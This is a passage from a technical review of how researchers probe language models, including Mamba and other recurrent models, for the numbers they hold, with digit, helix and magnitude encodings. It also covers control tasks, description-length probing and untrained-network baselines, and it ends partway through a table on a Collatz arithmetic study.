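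These models have more than one hidden state to probe. Every Mamba layer has its own recurrent state $h_t$ and a short convolution that keeps the last few inputs. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, a vector for each token that passes from one layer to the next. In the 8-billion-parameter Mamba-2 model that Yarden and colleagues studied, one layer's recurrent state has 1,048,576 entries, and each token's residual stream vector has 4,096.

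A probe on the residual stream can easily miss what the recurrent state holds. The output $y_t$ contains only what $C_t$ extracts from $h_t$, and $C_t$ depends on the current token. An operand could therefore remain in $h_t$ through a long stretch of text without appearing in any output until the equals sign. Finding an operand in the residual stream supports a safer inference than failing to find one, because Mamba has no attention. If a late token's residual stream contains an early operand, the information must have come through the recurrent or convolutional memory of some layer.

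### What Mamba loses first

In *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders*, Hossain, Logan and colleagues (2025) ran texts of 4 to 256 tokens through frozen Mamba models with 130 million to 1.4 billion parameters and saved the final recurrent and convolutional states. They then trained a second Mamba model to reconstruct the original text from these states. This decoder is far more flexible than a linear probe, so its successes show that the states contain the information, but not that a linear probe could read it.

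With the smallest model, the overlap between the original and reconstructed text, on a scale from 0 to 100, fell from 98.6 at 4 tokens to 85.0 at 128 and 66.6 at 256. In news text cut into 256-token pieces, its reconstructions left out 50.8% of the numbers, a higher share than for any other part of speech. The 1.4-billion-parameter model still left out 22.7%. For sequences of 256 random number tokens, the smallest model's overlap score was only 0.5.

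The wrong numbers were rarely close to the true ones. They typically had two or three characters and needed two character changes to correct. For the smallest model, their average error on the news text was 8.4 times the true value. A few large misses on small numbers can inflate that average, but the character counts also suggest that near misses were rare. A probe for the rough size of a lost number may therefore do little better than one for its exact digits.

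Hossain and colleagues suggest that numbers are hard to retain because each one is rare in training. In their sample of the training data, each distinct number token appeared 14 times on average, compared with about 16,000 times for a determiner such as "the". Some of the gap between word types may also reflect what the decoder can guess rather than what the state retains. The decoder is itself a language model and can often fill in a missing "the" from grammar, but it has to get a number from the saved state. The score of 0.5 is also hard to interpret, because the decoder had trained on ordinary text and not on long strings of random numbers.

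It is unclear whether a recurrent state loses older tokens more often, as a decaying memory would. Hossain and colleagues write that reconstructions left out the earliest tokens up to six times as often as the latest, but the caption to their plot of errors by position describes the opposite pattern.

A recurrent model can fail to recall a number for reasons other than the limited capacity of its state. Yarden and colleagues gave two Mamba-2 models a name to look up, followed by a list of names and ten-digit phone numbers, so the models needed to store only one phone number. Accuracy still fell as the list grew. Putting the word "target" in front of the right entry more than doubled the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on long lists.

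They then probed the recurrent state itself. To give the probe a short list of possible answers, they replaced the phone numbers with 20 professions. They fitted a linear classifier to each layer's flattened state, with about 21 million weights per classifier, using states taken right after the target entry and after later entries. In the lists with the extra word, the probes recovered the target profession more accurately and from earlier layers.

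To test whether the gates caused the difference in accuracy on the phone numbers, Yarden and colleagues copied the gate values at the target number's ten digits from the list marked with the extra word into the unmarked list. This raised accuracy almost to the level of the marked list, and copying in the other direction lowered it to the level of the unmarked one. Multiplying the gate values in the unmarked list by a constant could make accuracy nearly perfect or nearly zero. The state had enough room for the number, but the layers often wrote it too weakly.

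Yarden and colleagues trace the failure to timing. A layer sets its gates using only its representation of the current token. Without the extra word, a linear probe on that representation could not fully distinguish the target entry from the others until nearly ten layers in, and the gates reflected the distinction several layers after that. By then, some of the layers that matter most for storing the number had already processed it. An operand's readability may therefore depend on whether its importance is clear when it arrives. In "3 + 5 =", almost any number matters, but in a word problem that ends with its question, a model has to store numbers before the text shows which ones it will need.

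### Beyond the training length

Recurrent models can read inputs of any length, but their states can change in ways not seen in training once the input exceeds the training length. Kamber and Parhi show that the predictions of Mamba-1, Mamba-2 and Mamba-3 get substantially worse beyond their training length of 2,048 tokens. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025) found in *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models* that the spread of values in the state of a small Mamba-2 model nearly doubled between positions 2,048 and 8,192.

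The main problem here is interference rather than forgetting. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu compared a model's predictions with and without the earliest part of a text. In models that failed on long inputs, removing tokens from thousands of positions back changed the predictions a great deal. Old inputs interfered with recent ones, as in Jaeger's slowly decaying network. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu attribute the failure to states that did not occur in training. They continued training for 500 steps, starting each text from the final state of another. Models trained on texts of 2,000 tokens then worked on texts of 128,000 tokens.

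Kamber and Parhi doubt that training length is the whole explanation. They show that in a one-layer linear network, solutions that behave identically up to the training length can differ arbitrarily beyond it. Among their runs with large learning rates, higher rates led to recurrent matrices with slower decay or faster growth, and worse predictions on long sequences.

Matching nested brackets tests memory over much longer stretches. In *Exploration of Fast-Slow Latent Recurrence for Train-Short, Test-Long Generalization*, Takashiro, Koyama and colleagues (2026) used strings with 30 types of bracket, nested at most five deep. At each position, the network had to output the bracket that would close the most recent open one, or a star if none was open. They trained on 10,000 strings of up to 40 tokens. Their own model carries its state from token to token, like an ordinary recurrent network,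 and applies the same block five times to each token, like a looped transformer.

In the hardest test, Takashiro and colleagues opened a random series of brackets and then repeated a pair such as "()" to the end of the string. Half the answers only close the bracket just opened, so they need no long-term memory, while the rest require remembering the last bracket opened before the repetition began. A language model with 4 billion parameters, fine-tuned on the same short strings, dropped to about 50% at 20,480 tokens, the score of a network that gets only the easy half right. The recurrent model stayed at about 80% up to 100,000 tokens. If it got all the easy answers right, it also got roughly 60% of the hard ones right.

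Takashiro and colleagues froze the networks and fitted linear readouts to their hidden states. They used each readout to predict the bracket at one position in the stack, in strings unlike those used for training. The readouts recovered the stack more faithfully from their model than from networks without the repeated updates. This test is closer to an operand probe than the accuracy figures are, because it also covers open brackets that the network does not have to identify yet.

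The stack never holds more than five brackets, so longer strings don't require more capacity, but keeping a value intact through tens of thousands of updates is difficult. A fixed decay factor of 0.999 would shrink it to about $10^{-43}$ of its original size after 100,000 steps. A nonlinear network can avoid this by returning to one of a few stable states after each update, which removes small errors before they accumulate. Takashiro and colleagues found signs of this: on a repeating string, the state of their best model kept returning to the same regions. A digit also has only a few possible values, so a network could in principle hold one in the same way. A continuous value would be harder to protect because the network couldn't correct it to one of a few known values.

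### Using transformer methods on recurrent models

Most probing methods for language models were designed for transformers, but those that read the residual stream need little adaptation for recurrent models. Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2025), in *Do Transformer Interpretability Methods Transfer to RNNs?*, tested several of these methods on the recurrent language models Mamba and RWKV. In one experiment, they fine-tuned Mamba and a transformer of similar size to answer questions correctly when the prompt contained "Alice" and wrongly when it contained "Bob". They trained linear probes for the correct answer on easy Alice questions and tested the probes on hard Bob questions.

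Each probe's score is how often it ranks a randomly chosen true case above a false one, so 0.5 is guessing. Averaged over eleven tasks, logistic regression scored 0.76 on Mamba and 0.69 on the transformer. A simpler probe, which uses the difference between the average states for true and false answers, scored 0.78 and 0.75. These probes generalised at least as well on the recurrent model as on the transformer, though the comparison covers only one pair of models.

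A second method, the tuned lens, fits a linear map at each layer to predict the model's final output. It also worked on both recurrent designs, and its predictions improved with depth, as they do in transformers. In Mamba's early layers, however, it mostly returned the current input token. Paulo and colleagues attribute this to Mamba's use of the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and vectors back into tokens. An operand probe on an early Mamba layer, at the operand's own position, could score well for the same reason, so a high score there would not be evidence of memory.

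All of these probes read the residual stream. Paulo and colleagues used the recurrent state only for steering. They added the average difference between two kinds of prompt to the state and observed the output. For example, an RWKV model told a story in French after they added the difference between "Use French" and "Write in English" to its state just before its reply. This shows that information in the recurrent state can affect later text, but it does not test whether a linear probe could read a particular number there.

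## In what form do language models hold the numbers they are given?

To fit a probe, a researcher has to guess how a network represents a value. The one-unit and two-unit networks above held each operand as a magnitude, so a larger number moved the state further in a fixed direction. A language model might hold 347 as a position on a line from 0 to 999, as the separate digits 3, 4 and 7, or as both. The two codes differ in which numbers they place close together. On a line, 39 is ten times as far from 49 as it is from 40, but in a digit code it shares a digit with 49 and none with 40. A probe designed for one code can do badly on a state that uses the other.

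### Magnitude along one direction

Zhu and colleagues assume a linear relationship, since their ridge probe predicts the logarithm of an operand from a single weighted sum. Its predictions were often imprecise despite a high R². R² was high partly because the numbers varied widely in length, but it is a lenient measure even without that variation.

Suppose the numbers from 0 to 999 are equally common, so that their variance is about 83,000. A probe with an R² of 0.9999 then has an error variance of 8.3, or a typical error of 2.9. If the errors follow a normal distribution, rounding the probe's output gives the right number about one time in seven. To be right 95% of the time, the probe would need an R² of about 0.9999992.

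The imprecision could mean that the models hold numbers only roughly, or that they hold exact numbers in a form that the probe does not fit. Zhu and colleagues also tried a small neural network with 256 intermediate units as a probe. It had no clear advantage over the linear probe, and they concluded that the encoding is linear or nearly so. But both probes had to predict the number's logarithm. Adding 1 to a ten-digit number changes its logarithm by roughly a billionth or less, so getting the last digit right barely reduces either probe's error.

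### Errors that are close in digits

Levy and Geva (2025), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, started from the mistakes that models make. They tested Llama 3 8B on 5,000 additions of seven numbers with totals below 1,000. This model has a single token for every number from 0 to 999, so it outputs each answer whole, yet most of its wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10. In sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of the errors affected just one digit, often not the last. When the right answer is 833, for example, the model is more likely to output 823 than 834. If it were rounding a noisy magnitude, it would most often miss by 1 or 2.

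Levy and Geva also asked the model which of two numbers is larger, using pairs that differ in a single digit. It was right 94% of the time when the units differed, 97% when the tens differed and 92% when the hundreds differed. If the model represented each number as a noisy magnitude, 121 and 821 should be much easier to compare than 121 and 128.

An error in one digit can still come from a continuous quantity. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3-4B as it added three ten-digit numbers and wrote the answer one digit at a time. The digit in each column depends on the carry from the columns to its right. Wen and colleagues define a carry potential, in which $r_j$ is the sum of the digits in the $j$th column to the right:

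$$\Phi = \sum_j \frac{r_j}{10^j}$$

The carry is the whole part of $\Phi$. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens add up to 14 and the units to 11, so the potential at the hundreds is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51 and the carry is 1. Wen and colleagues propose that the model estimates this potential with some noise and then rounds it down. If so, errors should be most common where $\Phi$ is close to a whole number, and the wrong digits should be off by one. The model's errors followed this pattern.

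The hidden states at the final layer are consistent with this. In a two-dimensional projection, they formed a cluster for each output digit, and each cluster was divided into strands for carries of 0, 1 and 2. States with the same digit sum in their own column lay along a path from one cluster to the next, and their carry potential rose along it. A model may therefore hold a digit in one form and the carry into it as a magnitude. This would explain a digit that is off by one, but not the other kind of error that Levy and Geva describe, such as answering 633 instead of 833.

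### One circle for each digit

A digit code needs a different probe. Levy and Geva placed each digit $d$ on a circle at the angle $2\pi d/10$, so that neighbouring digits are 36° apart and 9 comes next to 0:

$$\mathrm{circle}(d) = \left(\cos\frac{2\pi d}{10},\ \sin\frac{2\pi d}{10}\right)$$

They then fitted two linear readouts of the hidden state, one for the cosine and one for the sine. Together, these give a point in the plane, and the angle of that point gives the digit:

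$$u = w_{\cos} \cdot h, \qquad v = w_{\sin} \cdot h, \qquad \hat{d} = \frac{10}{2\pi}\,\mathrm{atan2}(v, u)$$

The function atan2 returns the angle of the point $(u, v)$, here between 0 and $2\pi$. The digit 3, for example, is at 108°, where the cosine is −0.31 and the sine is 0.95. If the readouts give −0.20 and 0.80, the angle is 104°. Dividing by 36° gives 2.9, which rounds to 3. The point lies inside the circle, but the decoded digit depends only on its angle.

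Levy and Geva call this representation nonlinear because the digits don't lie along a line, but a linear classifier can still read it. The classifier can give each candidate digit $k$ the score $u\cos(2\pi k/10) + v\sin(2\pi k/10)$. This score is a weighted sum of the hidden state's entries, and it is highest for the digit whose angle is nearest to that of $(u, v)$.

Levy and Geva trained a pair of probes for each digit position on 1,800 of the numbers up to 2,000 and tested them on the other 200. On average across all layers from the third onward, the probes got every digit of a number right 91% of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B, which reads numbers one digit at a time. Probes that placed the whole number on one circle with 2,000 positions recovered it less than 1% of the time.

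Other number bases serve as a control. In base 13 or 14, numbers up to 2,000 have at most three digits, so the probes had fewer digits to get right than in base 10, but they still succeeded only 5% or 6% of the time. The exception was base 5, a divisor of 10, where they succeeded 67% and 72% of the time.

Digits on circles tolerate far more noise than positions on a line. If a thousand numbers are evenly spaced on a line from −1 to 1, neighbours are 0.002 apart. Neighbouring digits on a circle of radius 1 are 0.62 apart, and three such circles, one per digit, can represent every number from 0 to 999. The circles use six dimensions instead of one, but the spacing is about 300 times larger. Levy and Geva suggest that models learn digits partly because of this robustness and partly because base 10 is prevalent in the training text.

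### A helix that joins both

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, combined the line and the circles. They modelled the hidden state at an operand $a$ as a weighted combination of nine terms:

$$h_a = C\,B(a)^T, \qquad B(a) = \left[a,\ \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T}\right] \text{ with a pair for each } T = 2, 5, 10, 100$$

With one period, this is an ordinary helix, in which a point circles an axis as $a$ grows while moving steadily along it. With four periods, the point moves around four circles at once. The period-2 pair separates odd from even numbers, the period-10 pair gives the last digit, and the period-100 pair gives the rough position between 0 and 99.

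Kantamneni and Tegmark chose these terms after examining GPT-J, a 28-layer language model. Its hidden states for the numbers 0 to 360 had strong repeating patterns with periods of 2, 5 and 10. For numbers below 100, the states' position along the direction in which they varied most was also roughly linear in the number. This position jumped at 100, so GPT-J seems to represent three-digit numbers differently. They then fitted the matrix $C$ by linear regression, predicting the hidden state from the number, which is the reverse of what a probe does.

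The period-100 circle differs from a circle for the tens digit. On a tens circle, all the numbers from 10 to 19 share one point, and 20 to 29 share another, 36° away. On the period-100 circle, each step of one turns the point by 3.6°, so 19 and 20 are close neighbours. A circular probe for the tens digit could still succeed on either circle. After a suitable rotation, every number on the period-100 circle lies within 16.2° of the correct angle for its tens digit, and rounding tolerates errors of up to 18°. The accuracy that Levy and Geva report therefore does not establish that the tens digit has its own circle. The probe's errors would be more informative, because on a period-100 circle they should fall mainly on numbers that end in 0 or 9.

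To find out which form preserves the information that GPT-J needs for addition, Kantamneni and Tegmark used activation patching. They ran the model on a problem with a different first operand and replaced the state at that operand with a fitted approximation of the right one. They then measured how much the score (logit) of the right answer rose. At the best layer, each replacement raised it by:

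| Replacement state | Rise in the right answer's score |
|---|---|
| The actual state | 8.34 |
| Helix with four periods | 7.21 |
| The four circles without the line | 6.83 |
| The nine directions in which the states vary most | 6.13 |
| Polynomial with nine terms | 3.09 |

The polynomial can follow any smooth curve of magnitude, but it restored less than half as much as the helix. Adding the line to the circles also made little difference. On three other tasks, including integer division by 5 and multiplication by 1.5, the helix did worse than the nine directions of greatest variation. Kantamneni and Tegmark take this as a sign that those tasks use further structure in the states.

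### Probes with sine waves built in

A probe can also use many periods at once to recover the whole number. Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, built one for input embeddings, the vectors that stand for tokens before the first layer. Each number from 0 to 999 has only one such vector, so an ordinary classifier has no examples of the numbers held out for testing. Their probe avoids this problem by giving each candidate number $n$ the score

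$$s_n(x) = (W_{\text{out}} f_n) \cdot (W_{\text{in}} x)$$

Here $x$ is the embedding, and $f_n$ is a fixed list of sines and cosines of $n$ at various frequencies. Training adjusts only the two matrices. Because $f_n$ can be computed for every number, the probe also has weights for numbers outside its training set. The score is still a linear function of $x$, with weights that vary in waves as $n$ increases.

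This probe was almost always right on models from the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 families. For the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, it got four of the thousand numbers wrong (0, 4, 977 and 999). It consistently beat linear regressions on the number and on its logarithm, using the same embeddings. When the researchers shuffled the embeddings among the numbers, its accuracy was zero, so the sine waves alone could not have produced the result.

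Kadlčík and colleagues conclude that earlier probes strongly understated how precisely models represent numbers. Their comparison supports this for input embeddings, because they applied every probe to the same vectors. They did not re-examine the longer numbers or the hidden states that Zhu and colleagues studied.

In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) turned to hidden states. Their probe learned its own frequencies, and they tested it on every layer of six models, using numbers in ordinary sentences about subjects such as medicine and cooking. Accuracy was above 90% in most cases and lowest near the first and last layers. Probes fitted on one middle layer of a Llama model also worked on its other middle layers, so the encoding changes little between them.

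Llama 3 splits longer numbers into several tokens, and the last token's state also contained information about earlier ones. The probe recovered the second-to-last token with 99% accuracy, but it did much worse on tokens further back and failed almost completely on the fifth. The tuned lens, which predicts tokens without built-in assumptions about numbers, recovered number tokens from at most two positions back, with about 50% accuracy.

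The embeddings of OLMo 2 32B are an exception. They show little sign of waves, and the sinusoidal probe does badly on them. Yet Kadlčík and colleagues found that this model gets only 0.05% of additions wrong, so accurate addition evidently doesn't require sinusoidal input embeddings.

### Waves without readable digits

A repeating pattern in the embeddings does not guarantee that a linear probe can recover the digits. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) applied a Fourier transform to the embeddings of the numbers 0 to 999, taken in order, to measure how strongly they repeat at each period. They found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in transformers, in Mamba and other recurrent language models, and in older word vectors. Even a count of how often each number occurs in text has these peaks.

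They then trained several models with about 300 million parameters on the same text and fitted linear classifiers to predict the last digit. They report Cohen's κ, which rescales accuracy so that 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. The transformer scored 85. Two recurrent designs with linear updates, Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2, scored 78 and 80. The LSTM scored near zero, though its peak at period 10 was larger than the transformer's.

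Fu and colleagues constructed a simple example to show how this can happen. They write each number as $n = r + 10m$, where $r$ is the last digit and $m$ is the rest, and place it on a line at $Ar + Bm$. If $B$ is small, the numbers form ten tight clusters, one for each last digit. As $B$ grows, the clusters spread out and interleave until no linear classifier can separate them. But the peak and the differences between the clusters' average positions stay the same, so researchers who find a peak still need to fit a probe to learn whether the last digits are linearly separable.

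Adding residual connections, which let a layer's input bypass the layer, largely fixed the LSTM's failure. The training text also matters. When Fu and colleagues replaced the numbers in each text with those from another text, the transformer's score fell from 85 to 29, but the peaks remained.

These probes read the input embedding table, not the recurrent state. For Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet, they therefore show how a number is represented when it enters the network, but not whether the state still holds it in that form, or at all, after many updates.

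The periods appear to come from the written number system. When Fu and colleagues trained transformers on addition in base 15, the embeddings encoded remainders after division by 3, 5 and 15 instead of 2, 5 and 10. Llama 3.1 8B uses decimal periods even for cyclic quantities such as months. It represents the names of months on a circle when it reads them, but according to *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), it computes which month comes six months after August with the same base-10 features that it uses for ordinary addition.

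Gemma4-12B relies less on periodic features than Llama 3.1 8B. In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) found 22 directions in a late layer of Gemma that control its answers to additions and subtractions. When they replaced the hidden state's components along these directions with those from another problem, the model usually gave that problem's whole answer instead. The 11 directions most closely aligned with periodic features accounted for only 23% of this effect, compared with 84% in Llama. They measured the form of the result just before output, so the operands could still be encoded more periodically earlier in the network.

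### How the code changes over the layers

When Zhu and colleagues probed LLaMA-2-7B at an operand's last digit, the probes at the first layer gave nearly the same output for all numbers of the same length. By layer 10, the predictions followed the true values closely, but at layer 30 the errors had grown again. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the model first estimates a number from its token count and then refines the estimate. The operands were harder to read at the last token of the prompt than at the tokens before it, perhaps because they matter less once the model has computed the result.

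Kantamneni and Tegmark traced how the operands' information becomes a result in GPT-J. Attention, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copies the helices for $a$ and $b$ to the last token. There, the feed-forward parts of layers 14 to 18, which process each token separately, build a helix for $a + b$. Later layers turn it into an answer. On a circle, adding two numbers means adding their angles:

$$\cos(\alpha + \beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

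This requires multiplying the two operands' features together. A linear probe can add two magnitudes by itself, but it cannot compute these products. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step at which GPT-J computes them, and that the model uses the identity remains their hypothesis.

In *Addition in Four Movements*, Yan (2025) fitted linear probes at every layer of the 32-layer Llama 3 8B Instruct, at the last token before the answer. In two-digit problems, a probe for the arrangement of the operands (larger first, smaller first or equal) was most accurate around layer 10. Probes for the carries in three-digit problems began to improve around layer 14 and were nearly perfect by layer 19. Probes for sums in narrow ranges, such as 500 to 509, improved sharply between layers 16 and 19. Probes for the individual digits of the sum reached their highest accuracy only after about layer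 28.

Yan also applied the model's own output layer to the intermediate states, a method called the logit lens. The right answer first became the top prediction between layers 23 and 32, most often at layer 29. By that measure alone, the sum seems to appear about ten layers later than the probes detected it.

Yan reads the results as a sequence in which the model identifies the problem's structure, computes carries and sums, represents the result's digits and then prepares the output. The middle of this sequence agrees with the work on GPT-J, where the sum also emerges about halfway through the network. It is less certain that the digits emerge late. Within a range such as 500 to 509, the first two digits are always the same, while the digit probes had to handle sums of all sizes. The gap between layers 19 and 28 may therefore partly reflect a harder task for the probe. The curves also show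 only when a quantity becomes readable, not whether the network or the probe computed it.

### Overlap between quantities

Separate probes for an operand, a carry and a digit of the answer may read overlapping parts of the state. For each quantity they studied, Kumar and colleagues found the set of directions, typically about nine, along which the average state changes with the quantity's value. They counted two sets as overlapping if the smallest angle between a direction in one and a direction in the other was clearly smaller than for random sets of the same size. By this criterion, 78% to 91% of pairs of sets overlapped, depending on the model and the operation.

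A single shared direction meets this criterion, so two overlapping quantities may still differ in most of their directions. Some overlap is also unavoidable because the quantities depend on one another. If a state holds both operands as magnitudes, the direction for their sum lies in the plane of the operands' directions. Similarly, in 23 × 17, the product of the last digits, 21, determines both the last digit of the answer and the carry.

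Kumar and colleagues also compared candidate shapes within these sets of directions. In every comparison with a clear winner, the best fit was either a ribbon (a helix whose radius changes with the number) or a torus (a combination of two circles). They then removed the directions of related quantities from the states and fitted the shapes again. In 81% of 1,330 cases, the evidence for the shape was no stronger after the removal, and they classed the shape as inherited from the related quantities. These included all 217 cases that involved a carry or a digit of the answer. The other 1,113 cases involved the operands, their digits, and the various sums and partial products, and in 253 of them the quantity kept a shape of its own.

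The overlap makes it harder to change one quantity by itself. For example, replacing the part of a state that encodes an operand's last digit can also change the state along the directions that encode the carry. If the answer then changes, the operand's digit may not be the only cause.

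## Does a high score show that the network learned to encode the value?

Probes recover operands from trained networks with high accuracy, but training may not be the reason. The probe may have learned the task from its own training examples, using the hidden state only to tell inputs apart. Or the value may have been just as readable before training, because the input contained it and the random starting weights preserved it. Control tasks and description length test whether the probe did the learning. Probing an untrained network and the raw input shows how much was readable without training.

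### Control tasks

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) studied probes for part-of-speech tagging, which labels each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb and so on. They probed ELMo, a language model whose LSTM layers read text in both directions. Most English words nearly always have the same tag. A probe could therefore identify the word from the hidden state and output the tag that word had in training, even if the state contained nothing about grammar.

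To measure how well a probe can do this, Hewitt and Liang gave every word in the vocabulary one of the 45 tags at random and used that tag wherever the word occurred. ELMo cannot have learned these labels, so a probe has to identify each word and memorise its label. Selectivity is the gap between the two scores:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

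On ELMo's first LSTM layer, they found:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, through only ten weighted sums | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The four probes score almost the same on the real tags, but the one with 1,000 hidden units also got 92.8% of the random tags right. Its 97.3% on the real tags is therefore weak evidence that ELMo encodes parts of speech. Even the linear probe memorised many of the random tags. Alain and Bengio had compared probes to thermometers, but Hewitt and Liang prefer to compare them to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials.

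Control accuracy also depends on the network. The linear probe scored 96.6% on real tags from ELMo's second LSTM layer, slightly lower than from the first, but its selectivity was higher (31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that memorising is easier from the first layer because words are easier to identify there. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a prompt-based probe that scored 74% on random tags, although other tests had suggested that it learned little by itself. The paper therefore questions whether control accuracy comes from the probe alone. Each random label is a fixed function of the word, and the state contains the word.

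Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object that selectivity favours probes that memorise poorly. The ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table with no learned weights, and memorising words is part of knowing a language. Researchers still use control tasks, for example in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025).

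Control tasks are harder to apply to operands. Suppose the operand is a single digit and the control task gives each digit a different random label, so that 3 is labelled 8. A linear classifier can solve this by reordering its rows, using the weights for 3 to predict 8. Its accuracy is the same on both tasks, so selectivity is zero whatever the network has learned.

A control task is more useful when the probe relies on the order of the values. A regression that reads the numbers 0 to 999 along one direction fails if each number is assigned a random value, unless it has enough weights to memorise all thousand. With 4,096 entries in the state, it may have enough. The safest remedy is to test the probe on numbers that never appear in its training data, not just on new problems with the same numbers, because it can't have memorised their values. Levy and Geva did this with their digit probes.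 Kadlčík and colleagues' test with shuffled embeddings is also effectively a control task.

### Counting the effort

Hewitt and Liang had to restrict their probes to show a clear difference between real and random labels. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, changed the measure instead. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the hidden states, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If both have a probe that gives the correct label probability $p$, sending the label takes $-\log_2 p$ bits, which is almost zero when $p$ is close to 1. But Bob does not start with a trained probe, so the total should include the bits needed to give him one.

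In the version that Voita and Titov call the online code, Alice sends a small first block of labels without any help from a probe. Both then train the same probe on that block and use it to encode the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far and repeat until Bob has all the labels. With $K$ possible labels and $S$ blocks, the first of which holds $n_1$ labels, the total is

$$L = n_1 \log_2 K + \sum_{j=2}^{S} \sum_{m \in B_j} \big(-\log_2 q_{j-1}(y_m \mid h_m)\big)$$

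where $B_j$ is the $j$th block, $y_m$ is the label that goes with the hidden state $h_m$, and $q_{j-1}$ is the probe trained on all the blocks before the $j$th. A probe that learns quickly has a short description length.

Without a probe, each of 1,000 digits takes $\log_2 10 = 3.32$ bits to encode. A probe might assign equal probability to all ten digits until it has seen enough examples, then give the right digit a probability of 0.99, which takes 0.0145 bits per digit. The total is about 345 bits if the probe needs 100 examples and about 2,660 bits if it needs 800, though the final accuracy is the same.

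Voita and Titov measured both accuracy and description length on ELMo, using a probe with two hidden layers. On the word vectors below the LSTMs, the probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%), but the description length was 302 kilobits for the random tags and 173 for the real ones. On the first LSTM layer, the description lengths were 515 and 96 kilobits. Of the ten probe designs they tried on the word vectors, accuracy was no higher for the real tags in eight, while description length was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

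A second version of the code includes the probe's weights directly in the code length and lets training remove unneeded units. On the first LSTM layer, the probe for the real tags kept 55 and 35 units in its two hidden layers, while the probe for random tags kept 272 and 260. The rule connecting states to real tags is simpler and takes fewer examples to learn.

For a single digit, description length has the same limitation as selectivity, since reordered labels take as many bits to encode as the original ones. Both methods measure how much the probe contributed to the score, but they do not establish that training made the value readable.

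### Untrained recurrent networks

Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, probed LSTMs that had never been trained. They set the weights to random numbers between −0.1 and 0.1 and ran text through the networks. Then they trained probes with a hidden layer of 1,000 units to predict parts of speech, using all of the labelled sentences, 10% of them or 1%. The table gives the accuracy for the best LSTM layer:

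| | All sentences | 10% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained language model | 96.9% | 96.1% | 94.8% |
| Untrained LSTM | 93.8% | 90.6% | 74.5% |
| Most frequent tag for each word | 89.9% | 88.6% | 81.8% |

When the probe was trained on all the data, the untrained network scored only about three points below one trained on 63 million sentences. When the probe was trained on 1% of the data, the untrained network scored lower than a simple lookup of each word's most frequent tag.

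Zhang and Bowman suspected that the probes were using the untrained states to recognise a word and its neighbours, then memorising which tags went with which combinations. Such memorising works only with enough examples. To test their suspicion, they trained probes to identify a nearby word, out of about a thousand candidates, from the state at another position. The probes did better on untrained networks than on any trained one.

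That second test is close to an operand probe because it recovers an earlier input token from a later state. Jaeger's echo state networks show that a linear readout is often enough for this, at least over short delays. So an operand from a few tokens back should be readable from the hidden state of an untrained recurrent network. Training could make it less readable if the network learns to discard values it no longer uses.

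The comparison should use the same delay and the same distribution of starting weights as the trained network. Otherwise, the baseline can easily be too weak. Even without training, recurrent weights that halve the state at every step lose an operand much sooner than weights that rotate it.

Accuracy also tends to understate the effect of training. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe scored 96.3% on an untrained LSTM and 96.6% on ELMo's second layer, but its selectivity was 20.6 on the untrained LSTM and 31.4 on ELMo. Voita and Titov compared ELMo with a copy that kept the trained word vectors but had random weights in its LSTM layers. Sending the tags took 462 kilobits given the word vectors alone, 294 given the first random layer and 192 given the first trained layer. By this measure, training mattered a good deal, but the random layer still saved 168 of the 270 kilobits that the trained layer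 saved.

### The Collatz study

Gomezjurado Gonzalez (2026), in *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization*, used both an untrained network and the raw input as baselines for an arithmetic task. A transformer reads the digits of a whole number $n$ and writes the digits of the next number in its Collatz sequence:

$$T(n) = \begin{cases} n/2 & \text{if } n \text{ is even} \\ 3n+1 & \text{if } n \text{ is odd} \end{cases}$$

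The model has a six-layer encoder that reads the input and a six-layer decoder that writes the output. The study's main question was how many training numbers the model needs before it works on new ones, and the answer depends on the number base. In base 6, about 400 numbers were enough for 90% accuracy, while base 8 required about 6,000. When we compute $3n+1$ in base 6, the carry from each digit depends only on that digit. In base 8, the carry from a 2 or a 5 also depends on the carry it receives, so a change in the last digit can travel through a run of 2s and 5s to the front of the number.

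Gomezjurado Gonzalez then fitted linear classifiers to a base-8 model's final encoder states, averaged over the positions of the digits. The same classifiers also had to work from an encoder with random weights and from the raw digits, given as a list with one entry for each possible digit at each position. None of the numbers came from the model's training set. The accuracies were:

| Quantity | Raw digits | Random encoder | Encoder after 2,000 training steps | Encoder after 160,000 training steps |
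|---|---|---|---|---|
| $n$ mod 16 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Carry out of the last digit | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Leading digit of $T(n)$ | 0.607 | 0.852 | 0.939 | 0.995 |
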